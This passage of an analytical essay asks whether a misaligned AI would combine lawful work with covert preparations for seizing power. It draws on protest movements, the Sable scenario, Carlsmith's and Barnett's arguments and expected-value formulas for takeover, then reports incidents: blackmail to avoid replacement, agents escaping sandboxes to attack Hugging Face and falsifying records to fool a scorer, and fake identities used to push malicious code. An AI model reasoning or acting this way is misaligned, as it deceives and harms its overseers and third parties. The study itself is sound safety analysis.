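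The examples vary in how well they support the argument. In Thailand, bombers attacked the justice ministry in January 2006 during mass protests against the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra. He called new elections the next month, citing intelligence that people were trying to turn the protests violent. In Sri Lanka, moderate Tamil leaders could not control their movement in the 1970s. The Tamil Tigers displaced them, then fought and eventually lost a civil war. Albania is a weaker example. Its communist leader, Ramiz Alia, agreed to multiparty elections in December 1990 after crowds had lynched police officers and attacked public buildings. Those attacks look more like riots than organised terrorism, and communist governments had been falling across eastern Europe for over a year.

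Chenoweth's 2023 review judged organised armed violence harmful on balance and found the evidence on unarmed violence, such as rioting, more ambiguous. These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Belgioioso and colleagues, who found a benefit only from the more organised kind of violence. According to a Harvard Kennedy School summary of the review, Chenoweth suggests that experts may disagree partly because they use different methods.

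### Missing failures and different kinds of success

Datasets of campaigns leave out the ones nobody noticed, and Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argues that this affects failed nonviolent campaigns most. A guerrilla war makes the news even if the guerrillas lose, and any campaign that brings down a government is recorded in histories, but a peaceful movement that collapses early may leave almost no record. Dworschak cites a review by Fabrice Lehoucq that identified 13 South American campaigns missing from NAVCO. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for what counts as a campaign.

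Dworschak tested how much such gaps could affect the best-known finding from these data, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. He added simulated nonviolent failures, modelled on real ones, to one of the original analyses, which covered 134 campaigns. In most of his 10,000 simulations, a single extra failure made the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant. He concludes that the data are insufficient to settle the question, not that violence works better. The result was less fragile when he stopped controlling for the number of participants, but then influences missing from the analysis could have produced it.

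Dworschak did not examine armed flanks, but Chenoweth and Schock used the same version of NAVCO, and a peaceful campaign is presumably even easier to overlook when it has no armed flank. Omitting such campaigns when they failed would make campaigns without a flank look more successful than they were. Adding eighteen unrecorded failures would lower their success rate from 60% to 46%, the same as for campaigns with a flank. If the missing campaigns were small, adding them would also narrow the gap in participation. Nobody knows whether eighteen such campaigns exist, but the possibility makes the raw gap in success rates weak evidence that armed flanks cause harm.

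The critic Alexei Anisin also argues that NAVCO leaves out successful violent revolutions. In *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (2021), Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin welcomed his questions about the data but thought that values influence both research on civil resistance and criticism of it.

Researchers also mean different things by success. By Chenoweth and Schock's standard, Irish republicans failed, because Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. Belgioioso and colleagues would count the start of negotiations as a substantial gain. These different standards may help explain why campaigns alongside violent groups did worse than others in Chenoweth and Schock's raw figures and better in those of Belgioioso and colleagues, though the two studies also counted different kinds of violence. The one-year limit is also a problem, because a movement that keeps an armed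 wing in case lawful politics fails may not need it for decades. *Guest Editors' introduction* (Chenoweth and Cunningham, 2023) lists the complicated nature of revolutionary success among the problems that still limit this research.

### One leadership directing both tracks

None of these studies directly tests a multi-track strategy. NAVCO counts a campaign as nonviolent only if its leaders reject violence and urge their followers to do the same. A campaign whose leaders openly ran both tracks, as Irish republicans did in the 1980s, would not count as nonviolent. NAVCO's nearest cases are the 29 campaigns with an armed flank inside the movement, but many of those flanks may have been breakaway factions that the leaders opposed. Matanock's 21 groups come closer to using this strategy, but her data do not show how well it worked for them.

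Tompkins's results on repression and turnout are probably still a reasonable guide to the risks, though not to how large they are. Violence can bring repression and keep supporters at home no matter who ordered it, and a single leadership cannot honestly disown the attacks.

The benefit that Belgioioso and colleagues found is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on the government being able to reward peaceful leaders without rewarding the attackers. In their data they found no mainstream nonviolent organisation that had organised the terrorists or colluded with them, though they note that leaders would have had good reason to hide such a tie. A leadership that controls both the peaceful and the violent track can promise more reliably to stop the violence, which makes a deal with it worth more. But concessions to it would reward terrorism, which governments usually try to avoid.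 In the 1990s, for example, the British government would not admit Sinn Féin to formal talks without an IRA ceasefire.

The numbers are least useful for judging a track that stays secret. These researchers relied heavily on news reports and published histories, so they could count only violence that somebody had noticed. Operation Vula would not have changed how they classified South Africa, because the ANC already had a well-known armed wing. A secret network that never acts and is never discovered does not appear in the data, so researchers cannot estimate from these samples how often such networks are exposed, or how often one succeeds after lawful politics has failed.

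## The argument that a misaligned AI would combine lawful and covert routes

The ANC kept Operation Vula in reserve in case its open negotiations failed. A misaligned AI might have reason to do something similar, serving its developers and customers openly while it prepared to seize power in secret. The argument for expecting this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Several routes to power are open to the AI, some lawful and some covert.
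2. It can follow them at the same time for little extra cost.
3. They fail for largely separate reasons, so one can still succeed after another has failed.
4. If a covert route fails, the lawful one stays open.
5. The AI therefore does better by combining routes than by choosing one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the first premise of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book also tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that runs many schemes at once and could hardly get as far as it does unless something like the other three premises were true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the factors that would decide whether an AI should try to seize power. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual arguments about AI takeover, thinks an AI with good lawful prospects should not try to.

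Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on this conclusion, because they expect a superintelligence, an AI that can outthink all of humanity, to win whichever routes it takes. Hedging matters for a weaker AI that might fail, such as Sable for most of the story.

### Sable's schemes

In the plot, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic tests Sable overnight on hard mathematical problems, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Sable devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to gather knowledge and improve its own thinking. Because Galvanic will train it further on the results, Sable reasons in ways that this training will reinforce. Its aims then carry over into the version that Galvanic sells to large companies. Copies running at those companies steal Sable's weights, the numbers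 that determine how the model behaves, and one copy then runs unmonitored and directs the others.

From then on Sable is openly a commercial product, and Galvanic soon releases a smaller version, Sable-mini, to the public. Sable also covertly runs scams, supplies criminals with software and sabotages rival AI companies. It uses both open and covert methods to try to get into biology laboratories. It bribes researchers and funds questionable foreign labs, but it also argues for laboratory software with AI built in and promotes robotic labs, both of which an industry lobbyist could lawfully do. Any of these four methods could give it access.

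Those laboratory schemes run in parallel, but other lists in the story describe alternatives, of which Sable needs only one. For example, Sable steals its weights by "one of several possible methods", which might involve corporate spies, software flaws or data hidden in ordinary file transfers. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. A long list of options supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that an AI could try them all without one attempt spoiling the next.

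Sable's lawful track is also smaller than it looks. Copies of Sable-mini earn money by doing lawful remote work, but they get the jobs unlawfully, by posing as people in video interviews. Sable-mini's release is also partly covert, because Sable breaks into Galvanic and replaces the model the company meant to release with one that Sable designed.

About halfway through the scenario, the two tracks start to depend on each other, which makes them complements more than hedges in the terms used for human movements. Sable designs a virus that gives people several kinds of cancer about a month after a mild infection, and a researcher encouraged by an AI releases it. Humanity then gives Sable-mini every GPU it has so that it can work out a separate treatment for each patient, and robots replace workers who have died. The plague creates the demand for Sable-mini, but if people had no reason to trust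 Sable-mini, the plague would mostly have killed the workers who kept Sable's computers running.

Other published scenarios combine lawful and covert routes in different proportions. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares Sable's story with AI 2027, a scenario he helped to write. In AI 2027, an AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing, its developers release it for the usual commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy because that makes economic sense. An AI on this path has little to do in secret except hide what it wants. Alexander finds Sable's hacking and bioweapons needlessly dramatic, though he is comparing a rival's scenario with his own. Holden Karnofsky's scenario in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is closer to Sable's. He imagines a large population of AIs that bribe, fool and blackmail people, deploy military robots, and build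 infrastructure that humans cannot unplug.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is easy to accept for a very capable AI. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a world that screens orders for dangerous DNA and has much better computer security. They argue that a superintelligence with any way to do good also has a way to do harm, and that if humans blocked one way, it would find another, perhaps by founding a religion or buying robots to build a laboratory.

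Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, draws the opposite lesson from Sable's obstacles: people could have stopped it at each one. AI companies could guard their weights better, biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read a powerful AI's memories and messages for signs of a plot. Both sides may be right about different AIs. A superintelligence may simply switch to another channel when one is closed, but an AI slightly better than human experts has fewer alternatives, so each closed channel removes a real chance of success.

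Of the demands covered by the second premise, secrecy is a heavier burden than computing. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes passages of the book in which Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back because the proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". The proof would have made Sable's reputation and probably brought it more customers and more computing power, so the covert plan has slowed the lawful route even though nobody has discovered it.

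Running many routes at once also takes coordination. *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that his routes seem to assume a central body that directs everything using an up-to-date model of the world. Sable's unmonitored copy is such a body. It makes the schemes fit together, but investigators who found it might find everything else, as the South African police found Vula's plans on captured computer disks.

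The overall chance of success depends mostly on the third premise. An AI that tries ten routes, each with a 10% chance of success, has about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds if the routes are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%, and each extra attempt gives somebody another opportunity to notice.

The escaped copy would be a hedge against some failures of the lawful route. If Galvanic replaced Sable with a newer model, the lawful route would end and the copy would keep running. But a single cause could also defeat several routes together. If developers come to distrust an AI, they will give it less authority and watch it more closely, which damages both the lawful and covert routes. The AI may also misjudge the world in a way that affects all its plans, as Aidit did in 1965.

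The fourth premise is the weakest. In the story, intelligence agencies detect Sable's attacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI is behind the plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where AIs can solve the hardest problems in mathematics. He also reports Yudkowsky and Soares's general reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. That may be true of pandemics, where the response takes millions of people, but a company that learns its own product has attacked someone can respond much more simply by switching the product off.

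### Carlsmith's five factors

Carlsmith reduces the AI's decision to a comparison between its best plan in which it "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend, and its best plan in which it doesn't. The choice depends on five factors, which he illustrates with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and escape with $10 million.

| Factor | For an AI | For the employee |
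|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without takeover | How good its best cooperative option is | How much she likes her job and salary |
| Ambition | How much it values the power it would gain | How much she wants $10 million, given that she would be on the run |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | How reluctant she is to lie and steal |
| Chance of success | How likely the attempt is to work | About 50% |
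| Aversion to failed takeover | How bad a failed attempt would be | How much she fears prison, among other things |

The factors matter only for an AI that can plan, can carry out its plans, and cares about results far enough in the future for power to be useful. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs like this because customers want them for long, complicated work. He is much less sure that these AIs would have good enough reason to go rogue.

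He gives no numbers for the AI's side, but a simple example shows how the factors interact. Suppose an AI values successful takeover at 100, its best cooperative option at 60, and being shut down after a failed attempt at 0. If it has no inhibitions, it should attempt takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it dislikes the necessary lying and hacking enough to lower the value of success to 80, it needs a chance above 75%.

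Hedging raises the expected value of failure because the AI may be able to carry on with its ordinary work afterward. Suppose the AI values that work at 60, success at 100 and shutdown at 0, and that half of all failures go unnoticed while the rest lead to shutdown. An average failure is then worth 30, and an AI without inhibitions needs only a 43% chance of success to justify an attempt. If every failure led to shutdown, it would need a 60% chance. The case for hedging therefore depends heavily on failures going unnoticed or being forgiven.

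In the classic argument for AI risk, which Carlsmith associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, these considerations matter little because the AI can take over very easily by many different paths. It has no reason to fear failure because it will almost certainly succeed, and if it dislikes one path it can take another. It therefore needs to prefer a successful takeover only slightly to cooperation. With a 99% chance of success, the AI in the example should attempt takeover even if it valued cooperation at 98.

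Carlsmith thinks the trade-offs become much more complicated if takeover is hard. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of his essay, he discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make one paperclip and seizes the world to make sure it has succeeded. A 1% risk that humans would shut it down and destroy the paperclip makes the plan much less attractive. And if an AI can take over only by hacking data centres or lying to people, fairly crude training that makes it averse to hacking or lying might be enough to stop it.

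Carlsmith concludes that safety can come from shaping both an AI's options and its motives, much as societies prevent crime by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong. But the AI itself judges all five factors, so an overconfident AI might attempt a takeover that is bound to fail. This would be bad for the AI and could still be very bad for everyone else.

### Barnett's case for lawful gain

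In a comment on Carlsmith's earlier essay, Barnett argued that many discussions of takeover leave out an attractive alternative to force. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and buy an enormous number of paperclips with the proceeds. Taking over the world by force would mean fighting a wasteful war. Everyone whose plans the takeover would disrupt, including other AIs with their own aims, would have a reason to resist. Others might discover the plot too early, and a defeated AI could lose everything. Barnett expects any future war for control of the world to have humans and AIs on both sides.

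His argument doesn't depend on AIs being weak, kind or bad at planning. It also counts against hedging, because an AI that would prosper by obeying the law puts that prosperity at risk when it prepares a coup.

Barnett adds that the usual argument for AI takeover proves too much, because if powerful agents naturally tried to overthrow anyone whose values differed from theirs, the world would have seen far more attempts. Most people share few of their neighbours' values and still don't try to seize their houses. But people are roughly equal in strength, and the police protect the weaker ones. One reply to Barnett cited the Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans arrived. He accepted that a more capable population sometimes displaces a less capable one, but denied that this happens by default.

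In Carlsmith's framework, Barnett's argument amounts to saying that satisfaction without takeover could be high. The argument is much less reassuring if lawful gain could itself end in human disempowerment. AIs might come to own almost everything through trade and then use legitimate institutions to reduce people's rights, until a small human population lived in something like a nature reserve. In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, another participant gave persuasion as an example of a danger that is neither violent nor illegal. Barnett conceded there that his comment did not address a lawful and peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control. He doesn't think such a future would be very bad, because he expects the AIs to be sentient and sees no reason why humans in particular should hold most of the world's wealth.

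This is partly a disagreement about values, but it also affects what counts as a second route. If control that humans can no longer reverse is a takeover however the AI obtained it, an AI can pursue takeover entirely by legal means, by persuading people to transfer authority to it. There would then be no plot to detect, so the best defence would be to limit what authority people can give away.

Barnett's alternative also requires that the AI have a right to its own earnings and that its operators leave it running long enough to enjoy them. An AI that expects its operators to replace it in six months has little reason to care that honest work pays well over twenty years.

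### How an AI's position differs from a movement's

The human movements that survived exposure usually had supporters whom their opponents could not ignore, whereas an AI has customers. Some customers may become attached to it, as in the Sable story, where the AI befriends lonely users and recruits some of them. But customers can switch to another product and have no established way to demand that a government bargain with an AI on their behalf.

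An AI has no legal standing either. Germany's socialist deputies kept some protection after 1878, and Colombia's Patriotic Union regained its legal status in court. An AI cannot appeal to a court or hold a seat, and its lawful influence consists of permissions that its operators can withdraw without giving a reason. Its lawful activity therefore gives it much weaker cover than a party's does, and that cover comes from the company that runs it.

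Operators can also retrain an AI, which no government could do to a party. The Bolsheviks jailed in July 1917 came out of prison still wanting a revolution. Retraining might change an AI's aims permanently, or it might remove only the visible signs of those aims and leave the operators more confident than they should be. In the Sable story, the AI uses training for its own ends, although it has to predict very precisely what Galvanic will do.

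Copies of one AI might avoid quarrels like those between Hitler and his storm troopers or among Irish republicans. Carlsmith thinks copies are more likely than separately developed AIs to share long-term goals, but he notes that this isn't guaranteed. If each copy wants power for itself, their aims differ. Copies with the same aims would still need to communicate, and their operators could monitor or block the messages.

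In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a story with several AIs would be full of distracting detail about their factions and internal politics. They doubt that it matters whether one AI or a group carries out the plan. It mattered a great deal in human movements, as in the Bolsheviks' July rising and Indonesia's 30 September Movement. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that AIs able to merge their memories would have no such trouble. But when Sable builds a specialist version of itself to design the virus, it first cripples that version so that it will follow orders, which suggests that Sable isn't so sure.

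The similarity between copies of an AI prevents splits, but it also means that misconduct by one copy casts suspicion on the rest. Indonesia's government was wrong to infer the guilt of a whole party from that of a few plotters. The same inference is much stronger for copies of an AI, because they have the same weights. If one copy plots against its operators, the others may well do the same in the same situation, so the operators would be sensible to suspend all of them. Carlsmith adds that misalignment may be correlated, less strongly, across successive versions of a model and between companies that use similar training methods, so suspicion could reasonably extend beyond one product.

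The copies doing lawful work would be the easiest to target, as the Patriotic Union's candidates were in Colombia. A company can shut down servers it owns more easily than it can shut down a stolen copy in another country. So if the plot were discovered, an escaped copy might survive even if all the lawful copies were shut down.

If an AI's covert activity were exposed, other people's dependence on it would be the most likely thing to protect it. Dependence helped protect the ANC after Vula was uncovered and the Nazis after the Boxheim papers came out. A hospital or an army that relied on an AI might similarly hesitate to switch it off.

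But people can need AI without needing one particular AI. De Klerk could not replace the ANC with a similar organisation that had no secret network, whereas a company can often go back to an older model or buy a rival's. Being needed would strongly protect an AI only if every substitute was much worse, or if people suspected the substitutes too. Sable's plague creates conditions like that, because millions of patients need treatments that other systems apparently cannot supply.

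People can also depend on AIs for security. Carlsmith expects that restricting a superintelligent AI would take a lot of work by other AIs that are nearly as capable. People who discovered a plot might then have to ask a second AI to investigate the first, without knowing whether they could trust either. But a company that could not do without an AI might still keep it running under much tighter limits, as the British government kept Sinn Féin legal but restricted.

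### The formula with an AI's odds

The formula for a party with a secret coup plan can also describe an AI. Adding a covert route changes the AI's overall chance of getting the power it wants by S(1 − L) − E·L·D, where L is its chance of getting that power lawfully, S is the chance that the covert route succeeds, E is the chance that it fails and is exposed, and D is the share of L lost through exposure.

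Suppose S is 0.10 and E is 0.80, and exposure leads the operators to shut the AI down or retrain it, so D is 1. If the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding lawfully, adding the covert attempt cuts its overall chance to 15%. If its lawful chance is only 5%, the same attempt raises its overall chance to 10.5%. The covert attempt improves the AI's overall chance only when its lawful chance is below about 11%.

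So the operators' power to replace an AI can both discourage and encourage a covert attempt. It makes exposure worse for the AI, but it also reduces what the AI can expect to gain lawfully, so the AI has less to lose if it is exposed. An AI that expects its operators to remove its goals next month may have almost nothing to lose. Developers could give the AI better prospects, but if those include real power, they move the AI closer to a lawful takeover. It would be safer to give the AI things it values that don't involve power, if developers knew what those were.

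Nobody knows any of the four inputs. L depends on which rights and responsibilities people decide to give AIs. S and E depend on security measures that will change as the AIs change, and E also rises with the number of schemes and of human recruits who might talk. The historical studies give no estimate of E. D is the one that people can partly choose. A developer could commit in advance to suspending every copy of a model caught plotting, but it would have to keep that promise even if the model brought in most of its revenue.

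### An AI that has no need to hide

D stops mattering if opponents cannot act on what they learn, as was largely true of the Bolsheviks' opponents in October 1917. Bostrom calls an extreme version of this situation a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological or other superiority to dominate the world completely.

An AI with such an advantage would gain little from hedging. If force would succeed 99% of the time, a lawful backup could raise its chance of success by no more than one percentage point. The AI might still prefer a lawful handover because a war could wreck factories and power stations it wanted, but it would then be trying to avoid damage rather than guard against failure. Hedging is most useful to an AI of moderate strength, which has a real chance of either winning or losing if it uses force.

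Sable passes through this stage. For about three years it needs people to run its power stations and data centres, so it stays hidden and sustains itself lawfully by being useful to them. Once it becomes superintelligent and can build what it needs, it stops pretending.

Writers disagree about whether a real AI would get that far ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that one AI will probably cross some threshold of ability before the rest, as humans did and chimpanzees did not. Alexander objects that the story gets this result by inventing a technique that makes Sable suddenly much cleverer when it runs on more chips. He finds it more natural to imagine many competing AIs improving over several years. Carlsmith considers a decisive advantage disturbingly plausible if progress is very fast, though far from certain. By the time the first superintelligence arrived, slightly weaker AIs would have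 spent some time strengthening computer security and watching for trouble.

His optimism about avoiding a single dominant AI depends on those other AIs, but they might join a takeover or start their own. If several of them could easily win together, none would need a decisive advantage of its own, and exposing one might achieve little unless humans could still rely on some of the others.

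## What AI systems have done when lawful and unlawful means were both open

No recorded case shows a real AI system combining lawful and covert means in a long-term plan to gain power, though fictional AIs such as Sable have done so. Real systems have chosen between permitted and forbidden ways of finishing a task, and have sometimes used both. These episodes, and what developers did when they found out, bear on parts of the hedging argument, especially its premise that a failed covert attempt leaves the lawful route open.

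Nearly all the evidence comes from tests and training, and most of it concerns agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own using software tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents defied what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder. The incidents show that such behaviour recurs, but not at what rate, because nobody has a matching count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

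### Pleading and blackmail

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a report that describes the safety tests it ran on the model. In one test, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the model read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

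Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models attempted blackmail less often, according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*.

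The testers had deliberately left the model only two options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. When it had other options, it strongly preferred legitimate ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's summary that the model "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means".

The 84% figure therefore doesn't show how often Claude Opus 4 would choose blackmail when it could also plead, or whether it would turn to blackmail after a plea had failed. Even then, it would be switching methods rather than pursuing a multi-track strategy. The scenario also gave the model no lawful prospects that it could lose if the blackmail were exposed. An AI that wanted to survive wouldn't have to be unusually devious to try blackmail under those conditions, though a trustworthy one would still refuse.

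### Tasks with no permitted solution

Anthropic has since given 2026 models a similar choice in computer security, after Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four of these incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In another, an unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but continued in most reruns of the same situation.

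Anthropic simulated parts of the worst incident, using a task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real targets.

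Mythos 5 had less excuse, because in the original incident it kept asserting that everything was simulated despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that it was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. In July Anthropic largely accepted that the model had believed it was in a simulation, but by September it thought the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing.

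Mythos 5 seems closer to a person who avoids finding out whether they are breaking the rules than to a conspirator, who knows and tries to hide it. That is still dangerous, but it suggests that something in the model's training weighed against harming real people, and that the model reasoned its way around it. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and went ahead with the attack significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

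### A normal channel and false identities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found a clearer mixture of legitimate and deceptive means. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a computer-security challenge across seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

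In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It used the normal route, a proposal that a human maintainer reviews, but it also created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. After somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

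The permitted and forbidden means complemented each other, because the fake identities were useless without a real review process to influence. That process gave malicious code a respectable route into the project, much as a legal party can provide cover for a secret organisation. But the proposal and its invented supporters both relied on the trust of one maintainer, so both failed when the maintainer became suspicious.

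According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed it towards forbidden ones. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so that belief can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

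In October 2026, AI agents used permitted and forbidden means at the same time. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark that supposedly contained the problems. Epoch gave the agents a channel for writing to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages through it and tried more than 200 times to reach Epoch's evaluation logs.

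The agents tried to get in even though they had a permitted way to ask. Some also posed as Epoch employees. But their instructions practically demanded that they try everything, so the case shows more about what agents will do under extreme pressure to persist than about what they would choose without it. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not independently confirm this.

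### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July 2026 with a security test at OpenAI in which agents had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden answer (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from the unsolved 198.

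Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand the test's automated scorer so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got it. The attack could not have improved their scores, because the scorer did not check this.

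This finding makes it harder to read the attack as a bid for power. But some agents collected access and credentials with no definite use in mind. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An AI that wanted power would also seek resources and allies, but these agents appear to have wanted them to pass a test.

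The agents also used permitted means. Some requested access to restricted datasets through Hugging Face's normal process, and a few received it. One planned to make its request from somebody else's account because that account looked more established. Another proposed emailing a dataset's owner and asked the group for consent. Although the agents were already using a system they had broken into, one of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea.

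Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The clearest lawful choices were to refuse and to report the attack. OpenAI found other agents that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human and only a handful that considered it.

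The agents' secrecy also differed from that of conspirators. They often tried to get past automated security checks, and some falsified records of their own actions to fool the scorer, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues warn that they could have missed rare or well-concealed deception, and they relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 shows how misleading such reasoning can be. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, before agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and it did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things under other conditions.

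### What developers stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. The company quarantined the weights of the model that had done most of the damage, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype never intended for release. Even OpenAI's own researchers could not use the prototype after that, so it could no longer do permitted work either.

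The effects spread well beyond that model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar pauses after its own incidents and AISI's. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. That pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

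| Developer and period | What it paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, July–August | Research runs with code or internet tools | Some fairly quickly, others still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, July–August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until at least 26 August |
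| Anthropic, August | Outside security tests of unreleased models | By 31 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | After 11 days, on 1 October |

The Hugging Face attack was one reason for OpenAI's summer pauses. The company also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have critical hacking abilities, and it wanted stronger security before training such models further. It might have slowed down for that reason alone, though probably less abruptly.

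The new restrictions depended on a model's capabilities, whether or not it had misbehaved. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. An agent's refusal to join the attack did not exempt its model. Restricting the agents collectively made sense because they were copies of a few models, unlike the members of a political party.

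Commercial products were largely unaffected. OpenAI says the incident did not affect the functioning or availability of its products, although GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some of Hugging Face's private data. Wijk and colleagues even used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, because there was far too much material for three people to read. They acknowledge that it would have been hard to tell if the model was misleading them. At the end of August, Anthropic's partners still had access to Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards, and the company was drafting rules for its use.

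In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and hours later it announced a new pause in training its latest models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

Training resumed within weeks, but under tighter conditions. When OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, it barred internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. By August, some US lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

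Exposure did not end lawful work for most of these systems. This supports the premise that lawful means remain open after a covert attempt fails, but only weakly, because the developers believed the systems had been reckless in trying to finish a task. They might respond much more harshly to an AI that had been planning to escape their control. However, they also had strong commercial reasons to resume the work, and those reasons would remain after the discovery of a real plot.

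### Changing the models

Developers can also try to train the misconduct out of a model. In February 2026, months before its incidents came to light, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to exploit its training rewards. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began expanding its training to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely.

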